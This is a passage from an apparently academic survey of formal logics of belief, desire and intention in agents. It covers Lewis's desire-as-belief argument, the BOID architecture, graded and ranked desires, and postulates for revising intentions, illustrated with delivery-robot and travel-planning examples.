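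De Lima and colleagues timed an implementation on an example that they could enlarge by adding agents. Each agent adds 18 yes-or-no items to the description of a state, so one agent gives 2¹⁸ states (about 262,000) and 60 agents give 2¹⁰⁸⁰, a number with more than three hundred digits. The check took 0.07 seconds with one agent and 5.67 seconds with 60, about 80 times as long.

No program could visit 2¹⁰⁸⁰ states, so the result shows that the succinct formulation matters in practice. It is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on other problems, because every known algorithm takes impractically long on some instances of a PSPACE-complete problem, and a single regular example may be an easy one. The timings also cover only the static language, without the operators for belief change, so they don't show how long it would take to answer a question about the effect of Bob's parents'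 announcements.

### Can a desire be a belief about what is good?

In this model, an agent's desires depend entirely on a list of its beliefs. Many philosophers would object, because they hold a view they trace to David Hume, that beliefs represent how things are but cannot move an agent to act without a desire. For example, someone may believe that exercise is good for him and still not want to exercise.

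David Lewis turned the objection into a formal argument against the *desire-as-belief thesis* in papers of 1988 and 1996. The thesis identifies how much a rational agent desires something with how strongly it believes that the thing would be good. De Lima and colleagues mention it in a footnote. Bradley and List (2009) restate Lewis's argument in *Desire-as-belief revisited* as follows. P stands for the agent's probabilities, U for the strength of its desires, and p° for the proposition that p is desirable. A proposition in a subscript marks values after the agent has learned it.

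1. Desire as belief: U(p) = P(p°), both before and after the agent learns anything.
2. Invariance: Uₚ(p) = U(p). Learning that p is true doesn't change how much the agent desires p.
3. After learning p, the agent's probability for p° is P(p° | p). By the first premise, this equals Uₚ(p). By the second, that equals U(p), which by the first again is P(p°).
4. So P(p° | p) = P(p°). Whether p is true must be probabilistically independent of whether it is desirable.

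The last line is a strange requirement, and new evidence can make it false. Suppose Bob gives probability one half to his room being tidy by evening and one half to this being desirable, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has probability one quarter. If he learns that the two are not both true, the three remaining combinations have probability one third each. The probability that a tidy room is desirable is now one third, but given that the room is tidy, it is zero. The two are no longer independent, so the two premises can't both hold after he has learned this.

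Bradley and List reply that what Bob has learned, "not both", is peculiar because it concerns partly what happens and partly what is good. They divide each possible world into a non-evaluative part, which could contain all the physical facts, and an evaluative part, which specifies what is good, and assume that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. Learning a purely non-evaluative fact then never changes the agent's evaluative beliefs. If p is non-evaluative and p° is purely evaluative, desire as belief and invariance hold together, and continue to hold after any amount of non-evaluative evidence.

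Bradley and List see no reason to accept invariance when facts and values are correlated for an agent. Their example is a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. He would prefer a standard of athletic ability that favours high-jumpers. If he learned that he was going to do well in the sprint, he might prefer a different standard. His evaluation therefore reasonably changes with his beliefs about the facts. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when its premise of invariance is implausible.

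They agree with Lewis that desire as belief, invariance and the existence of such correlations can't all hold together. Followers of Hume reject desire as belief. Defenders of that thesis can instead reject either invariance or the existence of such correlations.

The reply does not rescue every version of the thesis, because even without invariance, *Desire Expectation Invariance* refutes all versions that imply only two levels of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) recommends a different thesis, that a rational agent desires things to a degree equal to their *expected* goodness, which reflects both how good something might be and how likely it is to be good. This thesis is consistent with decision theory, and both sides can accept it. *Desire Beyond Belief* explores another way out, which treats words such as "right" as indexicals like "here" or "now", so that the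 proposition they express can vary.

Lewis's argument doesn't apply directly to de Lima and colleagues' model, which has neither probabilities nor degrees of desire, but the model does satisfy a counterpart of invariance. Suppose an agent adds φ to its base, and φ isn't a formula about what brings reward. The possible states at which φ is true stay the same, and so do the attractive states. The agent is therefore realistically attracted to φ after learning it if and only if it was before. If φ has the form α → reward, the attractive states may change, and so may the attraction. This is close to Bradley and List's distinction between non-evaluative and evaluative propositions. Anyone who added probabilities to the model and equated the strength of a desire with the probability of "reward" would have to address the result about two levels of goodness, since "reward" is either true or false.

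The argument from lack of motivation is harder to answer for models of people, who seem able to believe that something is good and remain unmoved. It has less force for software, where "reward" means whatever the designer connects to it. If a program uses its formulas of the form α → reward to choose what to do, those formulas function as desires, even though the program stores them in the same list as its beliefs.

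### Preference without commitment

The 2024 model accounts for where the belief and desire relations come from, but it doesn't represent intention. After hearing from two adults, Bob prefers to tidy his room, but the model doesn't represent him deciding to do it. He has no plan that could rule out other plans for the evening, and no commitment that he could keep or abandon if his grandmother came home with a film.

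The logic also does not represent time. The only changes it describes are to belief bases, so t stands for Bob's having a tidy room, not for anything he does to get one. An operator for what happens if he starts now, or for what he must do first, would need the runs of Su and colleagues or the trees of Rao and Georgeff. Su and colleagues' model includes both intention and time. For agents with perfect memory and a shared clock, it also implies a form of persistence. If an agent's present goal implies that φ will hold at the next step, then at the next step its goal implies φ. But in their model the designer writes separate programs for what the agent believes, desires and intends, whereas Bob's beliefs and preferences all come from one list.

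## Agents with conflicting or graded desires

After hearing from two of the adults, Bob was both attracted to tidying his room and repelled by it. Logics that give an agent a single desire set can't describe this kind of conflict. Suppose every delivery in the robot's building wakes the resident, so the modeller leaves out the quiet delivery and keeps only dw, ¬dw and ¬d¬w. The robot wants to deliver its parcel and wants the resident to stay asleep. None of the three situations satisfies both desires, so its desire set is empty and, as before, every statement counts as desired. Requiring seriality would only exclude the robot from the model, even though such conflicts are common.

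Researchers have changed belief-desire-intention models in three ways to handle conflicting or graded desires. They have let some desires overrule others, ranked situations from better to worse instead of dividing them into wanted and unwanted, or given each desire a number for its strength.

### Rules that overrule one another

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, consider agents whose main difficulty is deciding which of their many desires and obligations to follow, rather than how to reach their goals. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of the four is a component containing default rules of the form a ⇒ b, "if a, then normally b". Conflicts can arise within one component, as when someone wants both to smoke and to be healthy, or between any combination of components, which gives fifteen types of conflict.

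The agent works out what to pursue as follows:

1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can overturn.
2. A rule a ⇒ b is applicable if the agent has already derived a and has not derived ¬b.
3. The agent applies the applicable rule with the highest priority, and adds b and everything that follows logically.
4. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new.

The resulting set of statements is called an *extension*, and a planner then looks for actions that would bring it about. If the observations are consistent, so is the extension, because a rule that contradicts an earlier conclusion never fires.

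Suppose the building has quiet hours, and the robot has four rules, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true:

- Belief: d ⇒ w (a delivery wakes the resident)
- Belief: ¬w ⇒ ¬d (if she is asleep, there has been no delivery)
- Obligation: ⊤ ⇒ ¬w (do not wake her)
- Desire: ⊤ ⇒ d (deliver the parcel)

If obligations have priority over desires, the robot first derives ¬w. The second belief rule then gives ¬d, which blocks the desire, and the robot waits in the van. If desires have priority, the robot first derives d. The first belief rule then gives w, which blocks the obligation, and the robot delivers the parcel and wakes her.

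Broersen and colleagues define types of agent by the order of the four components. An agent is *realistic* if beliefs come first, *social* if obligations come before desires, and *selfish* if desires come before obligations. It is *stable*, or "simple-minded", if its earlier intentions come before both desires and obligations. Six of the 24 possible orders are realistic. The table shows what the robot does under each of the six, first with only the four rules above and then with an added intention to do the opposite.

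| Order | Type | No earlier intention | Earlier intention to do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | social, stable | waits | delivers |
| BOID | social | waits | waits |
| BODI | social | waits | waits |
| BIDO | selfish, stable | delivers | waits |
| BDIO | selfish | delivers | delivers |
| BDOI | selfish | delivers | delivers |

An agent that applies its desires before its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. Richmond Thomason, whose logic of beliefs and desires inspired BOID, gives the example of someone who wants a long holiday but believes that he can't get time off work and can't have the holiday without it. A realistic agent concludes that it won't have the holiday, whereas a wishful agent concludes both that it will have the holiday and that it won't get the time off.

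Putting beliefs first does not always prevent this, because the rules work in only one direction. Without the second belief rule, the social robot derives ¬w from its obligation and then d from its desire. The rule d ⇒ w is then blocked by ¬w. The supposedly realistic robot therefore plans a quiet delivery, although its only belief rule is that deliveries wake people. To prevent this, the designer has to add the reverse rule, ¬w ⇒ ¬d, or include "if d then w" among the observations, where ordinary logic applies in both directions.

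An example in the original paper has the same gap. A traveller intends to go to a conference and is obliged not to spend too much there. She wants a good hotel, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight, so she can meet the obligation only by staying somewhere cheap. According to Broersen and colleagues, a social traveller takes the budget hotel, while a selfish one takes the good hotel and drops the obligation. But under their definition, the obligation rule still fires for the selfish traveller, because no rule derives overspending from an expensive flight and a good hotel. The outcome therefore includes the expensive flight, the good hotel and the conclusion that she hasn't spent too much.

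A fixed priority order does not resolve some conflicts. Suppose Al is obliged to do a task for Bob and an incompatible one for Chris, and should tell Bob if he is going to let him down. Comparing only the two tasks would leave out the conversation with Bob, which may matter more to Al than either task. When two rules have equal priority, BOID therefore computes a complete extension for each choice, and a further component selects one. Broersen and colleagues suggest several selection methods, including random choice, but say all have drawbacks.

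They also claim that in BOID a desire to go to the dentist can produce the belief that it will hurt without producing a desire for the pain. This is true of the rules, since a belief rule adds the pain. But the agent also takes its intentions for the next round from the selected extension, which contains both the appointment and the pain. To avoid intending the pain, the agent has to record which component each statement came from.

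### Ranking situations by plausibility and desirability

In *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, Emiliano Lorini gives each agent two rankings of the situations it can't rule out, one by plausibility and one by desirability. Situations can tie, and any two are comparable. If each ranking has a top and a bottom, the main definitions are:

- The agent *believes* φ if φ is true at all the most plausible situations.
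- The agent *desires* φ if φ is false at all the least desirable situations.
- The agent *strongly desires* φ if every situation where φ is true is more desirable than every situation where φ is false.

Desiring φ is intended to mean that the agent is at least somewhat attracted to every situation in which φ is true. The least desirable situations do not attract the agent at all.

Suppose the robot can't quite rule out a quiet delivery but finds it less plausible than the other three situations. It cares more about the parcel than about the resident's sleep. Only the order of the numbers below matters.

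| Situation | Plausibility | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| d¬w, quiet delivery | 0 | 3 |
| dw, noisy delivery | 1 | 2 |
| ¬d¬w, no delivery, resident asleep | 1 | 1 |
| ¬dw, no delivery, resident awake | 1 | 0 |

The robot believes that a delivery will wake the resident, since d → w is true in the three most plausible situations. The least desirable situation is ¬dw, in which there is no delivery and the resident is awake. The robot therefore desires a delivery and desires that the resident be asleep, although it believes it can't have both. Even if the modeller deletes d¬w, in which there is a delivery and the resident is asleep, the robot keeps both desires and still does not desire that she be awake.

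As with attraction, an agent that desires φ also desires φ∧ψ, because φ∧ψ is false wherever φ is false, including at all the least desirable situations. But an agent that believes φ may not believe φ∧ψ, because belief requires truth at all of the most plausible situations, and φ∧ψ may be true at only some of them. The robot believes d → w, but it doesn't believe "d → w, and I have delivered the parcel", which is true at only one of its three most plausible situations.

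It also follows that every agent desires contradictions, since a contradiction is false in every situation, including the least desirable ones. This is a much smaller problem than an empty desire set. In the earlier logics, an agent that desired a statement also desired everything the statement implied, so desiring a contradiction meant desiring everything. Here an agent that desires a statement also desires whatever implies it, and only contradictions imply a contradiction, so desiring one commits the agent only to desiring other contradictions.

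Even with this repair, an agent can't desire both φ and ¬φ if there is a least desirable situation, because one of the two is true in that situation. The robot can want two things that exclude each other only because it could also get neither, which is worse than getting either one.

Strongly desiring φ does not imply strongly desiring φ∧ψ. The robot strongly desires a delivery, because both situations with a delivery rank above both without one. It does not strongly desire a delivery that wakes the resident, because a quiet delivery ranks higher. It also does not strongly desire that she be asleep, because it prefers a noisy delivery to no delivery, even if she is asleep when there is no delivery.

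Strong desires can hardly conflict. Suppose an agent strongly desires both φ and ψ, and considers one situation where only φ is true and another where only ψ is true. Each situation would have to be more desirable than the other, which is impossible. So among the situations the agent considers, either ψ is true whenever φ is, or φ is true whenever ψ is. Lorini's example satisfies this requirement. Two vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each strongly desires not to collide and not to lose time. A collision costs both vehicles time, so a vehicle that loses no time has also avoided a collision.

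An agent can compare options optimistically, by the best situations under each, or pessimistically, by the worst. Lorini calls a preference *realistic* if the agent compares only the most plausible situations. Here, those are dw and ¬dw, where the resident is awake, and ¬d¬w, where she is asleep. An optimistic robot prefers her to be awake, because the best case is then a delivery. A pessimistic robot prefers her to be asleep, because this rules out the worst case, in which she is awake and there is no delivery.

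The two rankings are independent, so there is no realism condition. Lorini shows how to add a mild form of wishful thinking, in which an agent believes whatever it strongly desires unless it already believes the opposite. Thomason's holidaymaker goes further, since he expects his holiday despite having reasons to think it impossible.

Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, use the same pair of rankings but define a desire as whatever is true at all the most desirable situations. Desires must then be consistent again, and they argue that such desires are enough to define intentions. In their logic, an agent may intend φ if it desires φ, φ is true at some situation in the model, and it doesn't already believe φ. The second condition is weak because the agent may find that situation implausible. With the rankings in the table,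 a quiet delivery meets all three conditions, although the robot believes it won't happen. Requiring φ to be true at one of the *most plausible* situations would exclude it.

### Numbers for desires and intentions

Rankings don't show how much better one situation is than another. In *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, Casali, Godo and Sierra give beliefs, desires and intentions degrees between 0 and 1. They grade what an agent would like (positive desire) separately from what it rejects (negative desire), so the agent can distinguish an outcome it wants from one it would merely tolerate.

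One example is a travel agent program for María, who wants to leave Buenos Aires for a few days. She desires a mountain resort to degree 0.8 and rafting to degree 0.6, and rejects to degree 0.7 any destination more than 1,000 km away. Each possible situation has a degree of positive preference, and the degree of desire for a proposition φ is the lowest such value among the situations where φ is true. Every mountain holiday, with or without rafting, is therefore worth at least 0.8 to María. She can rate the combination of mountains and rafting higher, and gives it 0.95. "Mountains or rafting" gets only 0.6, because she might end up with rafting alone.

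This resembles Lorini's definition, except that it requires a guaranteed minimum value rather than a place above the bottom of the ranking. A weaker form of the original problem also returns. If someone's desire to move to Paris has degree 0.7 and her desire not to move has degree 0.4, every situation is worth at least 0.4 to her, so she desires everything to at least that degree. The basic logic allows this, but a designer can exclude it by requiring that at least one situation have no positive value.

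Two other optional conditions limit wanting and rejecting the same thing. María breaks her ankle and now rejects climbing with degree 1, but the program still contains her earlier desire to climb, with degree at least 0.8. The basic logic allows both. One condition requires the two degrees to add up to no more than 1, and a stricter one forbids wanting and rejecting the same thing to any degree. Under either condition, the program has to change these degrees, presumably by dropping the desire to climb.

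The strength of an intention also depends on the plan. If φ is a goal and α a plan for achieving it, the rule is:

strength of intending φ by α = h(r · (u(d) − c))

Here d is the degree to which the agent desires φ, and u(d) is the most it would pay for something it desires to that degree. The plan's cost is c, and r is the agent's degree of belief that carrying out α will achieve φ. The non-decreasing function h converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The agent carries out the plan it intends most strongly.

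Suppose María desires a trip to degree 0.8, and u(d) = 1,000 × d is the most she would pay, in dollars, for something she desires to degree d. She would then pay up to $800 for the trip. The function h divides a dollar amount by 1,000 and returns 0 for any loss.

| Plan | Belief that it will satisfy her | Cost | r · (u(d) − c) | Strength of intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided tour | 0.9 | $500 | 0.9 × $300 = $270 | 0.27 |
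| Cheap package | 0.6 | $300 | 0.6 × $500 = $300 | 0.30 |

The program recommends the cheap package. Casali and colleagues interpret r · (u(d) − c) as an expected benefit, but this formula also multiplies the cost by r, which is correct only if María gets her money back whenever the trip disappoints her. If she pays either way, the expected benefit is r · u(d) − c. That is $220 for the guided tour and $180 for the cheap package, so the program would recommend the guided tour instead.

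An earlier version of the model, in Casali, Godo and Sierra's *A Logical Framework to Represent and Reason about Graded Preferences and Intentions*, uses a simpler rule. It scales costs to between 0 and 1 and scores each package by averaging the degree of desire with 1 minus the cost. Mendoza and San Rafael both offer mountains and rafting, which María desires to degree 0.95, at costs of 0.60 and 0.70. Mendoza scores (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675 and San Rafael (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625, so the program recommends Mendoza. A belief that a package will satisfy María only has to exceed a threshold, and confidence beyond that threshold doesn't raise the score.

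Neither formula includes negative desires. The planner uses them to exclude plans before scoring the rest, so it may exclude a resort 1,100 km away no matter how good or cheap it is. This makes sense for something María can't tolerate, but less sense for a long drive she would accept for a good enough resort.

### What expected utility can weigh and rankings can't

Classical decision theory handles conflicting desires by giving every possible outcome a single number, its utility. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. A rational agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility. The robot delivers if it assigns a higher utility to a noisy delivery than to a quiet evening without one.

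The drawback is that someone has to supply the numbers. BOID needs only an ordering of its rules, and Lorini's agents need only two rankings. Rankings are enough when one option is at least as good as another in every circumstance and better in some, because the probabilities and the size of the difference then don't matter, provided the choice doesn't affect how likely each circumstance is.

Degrees of belief and desire matter when an agent has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs or a lift that is quicker but might break down with the parcel inside. A quick delivery has utility 10, a slow one 8, and a breakdown −100. If the chance of a breakdown is p, the expected utility of taking the lift is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. This exceeds the stairs' utility of 8 when p is below about 1.8%. The robot should therefore take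 the lift if the chance of a breakdown is one in a thousand, and the stairs if it is one in ten.

A plausibility ranking can't separate these two cases, because a breakdown is less plausible than a working lift in both. If the robot considers only the most plausible situations, it takes the lift even when the chance of a breakdown is one in ten. If it plans for the worst situation it can't rule out, it takes the stairs even when the chance is one in a thousand. Neither policy gives the right answer in both cases.

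Priorities between desires can be just as rigid. Dastani and van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, compare decisions by the desires they leave unreached. A desire is unreached if its condition holds but the agent doesn't expect to get its object. The comparison ignores desires that both decisions leave unreached, and the worse decision is the one that leaves the highest-ranked remaining desire unreached. Suppose a robot must choose between delivering one urgent letter and delivering a hundred parcels. If the letter ranks above each parcel, the robot should deliver the letter, however small the difference in urgency. A ranking of whole situations avoids this, because the modeller can place a hundred deliveries above one, but it still can't weigh how good an outcome is against how likely it is.

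A conditional desire counts as unreached only if its condition holds, so an agent can also avoid leaving it unreached by keeping the condition false. Suppose someone wants a dog, and wants even more strongly to have a garden if she has a dog, but she cannot get a garden. If she buys the dog, she leaves the stronger desire unreached, and if she doesn't, she leaves only the weaker one unreached. She should therefore do without the dog, which seems right. The same reasoning also favours making no promises if someone wants above all to keep the promises they make.

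Degrees of desire allow trade-offs, but the results depend on how the designer converts the degrees into a common unit such as money. Suppose María is certain that either of two trips will satisfy her: a mountain trip that she desires to degree 0.8 and that costs $500, or a rafting trip that she desires to degree 0.6 and that costs $350. If she would pay 1,000 × d dollars for a trip she desires to degree d, the mountain trip is better, because it is worth $300 more to her than it costs, compared with $250 for rafting. If she would pay 1,000 × √d dollars, rafting is better, by about $425 to $394. Both conversions preserve the order of her desires, so the degrees alone don't determine which trip she should take. Expected-utility theory also needs meaningful numbers, which theorists usually derive from the gambles an agent would accept.

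Scoring plans also gives the agent no reason to keep to the plan it has chosen. Under the averaging rule, Mendoza scores 0.05 higher than San Rafael. If Mendoza's cost rises from 0.60 to 0.71, its score falls to 0.62 and San Rafael becomes the stronger intention, even if María has already told her friends where to meet her. An agent that maximises expected utility would switch just as readily, unless its designer had included the trouble of changing plans in the utility calculation.

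## Revising intentions when beliefs or desires change

Unlike María's travel program, commitment strategies give weight to an existing intention, but each governs one intention at a time. An agent with several intentions also has to decide which to keep when its beliefs or desires change, and which new ones to adopt.

Leask's doctoral thesis on this problem, *GROVE*, describes a Mars rover that intends to collect several rocks and put them in a bin. On the way it spots another interesting rock and has to work out whether it will fit in the container with the others or should replace one of them. The new rock turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, so collecting it is impossible. At the bin, one rock falls in by accident, which makes the intention to deposit it pointless. Another falls on the ground, and the rover should pick it up and try again, because the plan has failed but the goal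 is still achievable.

Changing one intention can also lead an agent to change others. A rover that drops its plan to collect a rock has room for a different one, and a rover that cancels a trip no longer has a reason to charge its battery for it.

### A structure with values and costs

In 2010 there was little work on revising intentions, although researchers had studied the revision of beliefs for decades. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, describe an agent by five components:

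- **Beliefs (B):** everything that follows from a finite belief base.
- **Desires (D):** a finite list of formulas.
- **Intentions (I):** a set of *recipes*. A recipe ⟨α, θ⟩ pairs an action α with a result θ, which is the goal of that intention.
- **Value (v):** a number, zero or more, for every set of desires.
- **Cost (c):** a number for every set of actions. Adding an action never makes a set cheaper, but two actions may cost less together than separately.

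Each recipe also has a *feasibility statement*, the statement that the agent can carry out α now and that doing so would make θ true.

The *benefit* of a set of intentions is the value of the desires that would be satisfied if all its goals came true, minus the cost of its actions. Desires that follow from the goals and the agent's other beliefs count too, so the agent gets credit for welcome side effects. Five conditions define rationality:

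- A1. The agent's beliefs are consistent.
- A2. The agent believes the feasibility statement of every recipe it intends.
- A3. Its goals are consistent with one another.
- A4. It does not already believe that any of its goals is true.
- A5. No other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a higher benefit.

An agent that meets A1 to A4 is *weakly rational*, and one that meets all five is *rational*. Like Rao and Georgeff's strong realism, A2 prevents a robot from intending a delivery while it is unsure whether the street door is locked.

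### Postulates for each kind of change

Grant and colleagues take belief revision as given, relying on the AGM tradition of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In that tradition, an agent accepts new information, stays consistent if the information is consistent, and simply adds the information if it fits what it already believes. Their own postulates specify what happens to the other components.

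| Change | Direct effect |
|---|---|
| Add a belief | The agent revises B to include it |
| Remove a belief | The agent gives it up, along with enough of B that it no longer follows |
| Add a desire | D gains the desire, and v gains a value for every set containing it |
| Remove a desire | D loses the desire, and v loses those values |
| Add an intention | None, or a change in beliefs, costs or desires that makes the intention rational |
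| Remove an intention | None, or the agent gives up its feasibility statement |

After any of these changes, the agent chooses its intentions again so that they satisfy A1 to A5. If several sets are equally good, the agent follows a *parsimony* condition and takes one that keeps as many of its old intentions as possible and, if there is still a tie, one with the fewest intentions overall.

Adding an intention is difficult because a rational agent already has the best intentions available. If its owner orders it to adopt another, it can comply without changing anything else only if an equally good set of intentions includes the new one. Otherwise, Grant and colleagues have the agent change whatever prevents it from complying, which may mean coming to believe that the action is feasible, treating the action as free, or acquiring a desire for the result. In their example, a boss tells an employee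 to call a customer about a meeting, and the employee comes to value the meeting as much as everything else he wants combined. They admit that such figures are arbitrary.

They also claim that making the action free always works, provided the agent believes the feasibility statement and doesn't believe that the result is already true. This fails when goals conflict. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether the porch light is on, and intends to switch it on for a benefit of 9. Its owner orders it to intend that the light be off. By A3 the robot can't have both goals, and having the light off is worth nothing to it, even if switching it off is free. So no best set contains the intention its owner ordered.

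### The robot loses its lift

Suppose the delivery robot desires to deliver its parcel, which is worth 12, and to collect a returned parcel left beside the lift, which is worth 4. Achieving both is worth 16. Delivering by the lift subtracts 4 from the value achieved, and delivering by the stairs subtracts 8. Collecting the returned parcel subtracts 5 if it takes a separate trip, but only 2 more if the robot is already going to the lift.

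| Intended actions | Value | Cost | Benefit, lift working | Benefit, lift broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lift | 12 | 4 | 8 | not feasible |
| stairs | 12 | 8 | 4 | **4** |
| fetch | 4 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| lift, fetch | 16 | 6 | **10** | not feasible |
| stairs, fetch | 16 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| lift, stairs | 12 | 12 | 0 | not feasible |
| all three | 16 | 14 | 2 | not feasible |

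While the lift works, the robot intends to take it and to fetch the returned parcel on the way. When the robot learns that the lift is out of order, it stops believing the feasibility statement for the lift, so A2 excludes every set that includes the lift. The best remaining set contains only the stairs. The robot therefore also drops its intention to fetch the returned parcel. It could still do so, but the parcel isn't worth a separate trip.

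Parsimony only breaks ties between equally good sets, so the robot still drops that intention. If the returned parcel were worth 5, the robot would get a benefit of 4 from the stairs whether or not it fetched the parcel, and under parsimony it would keep the intention. At any lower value, the robot drops it.

Suppose instead that the lift works but the customer cancels the order, so the robot no longer wants the delivery. Fetching the returned parcel has a benefit of −1 on its own, so the robot ends up with no intentions. Under single-minded commitment, it would have had to continue with the delivery.

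A new belief can also change the agent's intentions without making any of them impossible. In Grant and colleagues' main example, a man in Paris intends to take a taxi to Orly airport, have a good meal there and fly to London, for a benefit of 510. A friend then promises him dinner at a fine restaurant in London. His old plan still has a benefit of 510, but he can now get the good meal without paying for it. Taking the bus and eating takeaway food has a benefit of 560, so he gives up the taxi and the airport meal. Eating at home before taking the bus is equally good and keeps just as much of the old plan, so the postulates don't determine which of the two he chooses.

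Strictly, this man isn't even weakly rational. The structure doesn't represent time, so the result of flying is "if I am at the airport, I am in London". He believes that he isn't at the airport, which in classical logic implies this conditional. He therefore already believes one of his goals, which A4 forbids.

The robot had only eight sets to compare, but with n recipes there are 2ⁿ. Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether a weakly rational agent could do better is NP-complete, so every known method takes impractically long in some cases. The agent also cannot safely limit its search to sets close to its current one. In their example with two actions, four small changes to the same beliefs each lead to a different one of the four possible sets of intentions.

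### Storing intentions with times

Grant and colleagues also set aside cases where one intended action affects whether another is possible. A household robot that has to buy ingredients at two and cook at six needs both time and such dependencies. Shoham (2009), in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, treats the problem as one of managing databases. A planner stores beliefs in one database and intended actions, each with a time, in another. The two must remain consistent as entries change. As van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, report them, Shoham's conditions are:

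- The agent's beliefs are consistent.
- It intends at most one action at any given time.
- If it intends an action, it believes that the action's effects will follow.
- If it intends an action, it does not believe that the action's preconditions will be false.

The last two conditions treat effects and preconditions differently. A robot that intends to go shopping can plan dinner assuming it will have the ingredients, even if it doesn't yet know how it will get to the shop.

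The condition about effects brings back the puzzle of Little Nell, in which a rescuer drops his plan because he believes it will save her. The later logics avoid this by separating two kinds of belief, a distinction credited to van der Hoek and Wooldridge. *Strong* beliefs concern what is possible or inevitable however the agent acts. *Weak* beliefs also assume that the agent will carry out its intentions. The rescuer weakly believes that he will save Nell, but strongly believes only that he can. As in Rao and Georgeff's logic, believing that he can save her gives him no reason to stop.

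van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, compute the weak beliefs by adding to the strong ones a statement that each intended action will take place at its time, and then drawing all the consequences. Their robot, Bobby, has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, but not for both. If it intends to buy food and then cook, it weakly believes that it won't buy the equipment.

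### Corrections to the first logic

Icard, Pacuit and Shoham published a logic for the database view in 2010 and claimed, without giving proofs, that its axioms were sound and complete. The 2015 paper showed that one axiom, meant to ensure that an action is possible whenever its precondition is true, was not sound. The possibility operator, unlike the statements in the logic, had no time attached, so the logic couldn't express that an action is possible at the time its precondition is true, given what has happened so far. The paper also proved that no ordinary system of axioms, with finite formulas and rules, could be both sound and complete for this logic. Adding a time to the operator solved both problems.

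The test for whether intentions fit the agent's beliefs was also too weak. It required only that the preconditions of all the intended actions be true in some possible course of events, even one in which the agent performs none of those actions. Bobby could pass this test while intending to buy food at noon and equipment at one, because if it buys nothing, it has enough money at noon for food and at one for equipment. The 2020 logic gives each sequence of actions its own precondition. Bobby believes that the precondition for buying food and then equipment is false, so the two intentions are not *coherent* with its beliefs under this logic.

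### Which intentions survive

In the 2020 theory, the agent first revises its strong beliefs without considering its intentions, which prevents wishful thinking. It then revises its intentions according to five postulates:

- P1. The resulting intentions are coherent with its beliefs.
- P2. The agent adopts the new intention if that intention is coherent with its beliefs on its own.
- P3. If the new intention is coherent with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all.
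- P4. The agent adopts nothing except the new intention.
- P5. It does not drop more intentions than it has to.

Under this theory, the delivery robot responds differently when the lift breaks down. It drops its intention to take the lift but keeps its intention to fetch the returned parcel, because fetching it is still possible. P4 prevents it from intending to take the stairs until its planner proposes them. If the planner does, the robot takes the stairs and fetches the parcel, for a benefit of 3. The robot that follows Grant and colleagues' rules gets a benefit of 4, but has to compare all the feasible sets.

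The agent also does better to consider new beliefs and new intentions together. Suppose someone intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and also decides to see a film at the time of the meal. If she considers both changes at once, she keeps the dentist appointment and goes to the film. If she considers the eating restriction first, she may cancel the dentist to keep the meal, and then give up the meal for the film, even though she could have gone to both the dentist and the film.

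Under P2, a new intention takes priority however trivial it is. The 2020 paper opens with an early version of Bobby that sets out for beer, abandons the trip to clean the house, then abandons the cleaning to clear snow off a car. P2 would permit this whenever the orders conflict. The theory assumes that the planner has already decided to adopt the new intention, so it doesn't address when an agent should resist one.

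The theory also doesn't represent the costs of actions. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment later, and could afford both only by robbing a bank in between. The two intentions are coherent, so Bobby adopts both and weakly believes that it will rob the bank. To prevent this, the designer has to give Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank, or remove the action. Either solution represents robbery as something Bobby can't do, rather than something it should refuse to do. In Grant and colleagues' structure, the robbery could have a very high cost, but that structure can't represent a robbery at one time paying for a purchase at another.

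A representation theorem describes the agents that satisfy all these postulates. Such an agent ranks the possible models of its world, and when it receives new information, it believes whatever is true in all the highest-ranked models that fit the information. A *selection function* determines which intentions it keeps. The theorem applies only up to a fixed time, because a single formula can't describe an endless future. It is more informative about beliefs than about intentions, because the postulates on belief are equivalent to having a suitable ranking, while the conditions on the selection function only restate P1 to P5 in different notation.

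### When success is only probable

A plan that depends on luck is coherent under this definition. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, in *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, give the example of Theo, who has $5 and wants to go to a concert that costs $5. If he goes to the ticket office, he has at least a 90% chance of getting in, and if he stays at home, he has at most a 1% chance of receiving a free ticket in the post. He now also wants to buy a $5 drink tomorrow. He can have both only if he stays at home and the free ticket arrives.

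Motamed and colleagues therefore require some way of acting that achieves all the agent's intentions with a probability above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, Theo may intend either the concert or the drink, but not both. The threshold also affects his weak beliefs. If he intends only the concert, the 5% threshold excludes waiting for a free ticket, so he weakly believes that he will have spent his money. With a threshold of zero, he wouldn't have this belief.

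A high threshold can force an agent to drop an intention just because it has many. Suppose the threshold is 90% and an agent has three unrelated intentions, each with a 95% chance of success. Its chance of achieving all three is only about 86%, so it has to drop one.

### GROVE: comparing whole executions

Leask notes that Grant and colleagues leave out time, while the other database models do not ask whether an agent's intentions are the best available. GROVE is an attempt to account for both in terms that agent programmers already use. Each goal has a *goal-plan tree*, which contains the plans for achieving the goal, the subgoals of those plans, and the plans for the subgoals. The agent then decides what to do as follows:

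1. It derives *traces* from each tree. A trace is one complete sequence of steps for achieving the goal.
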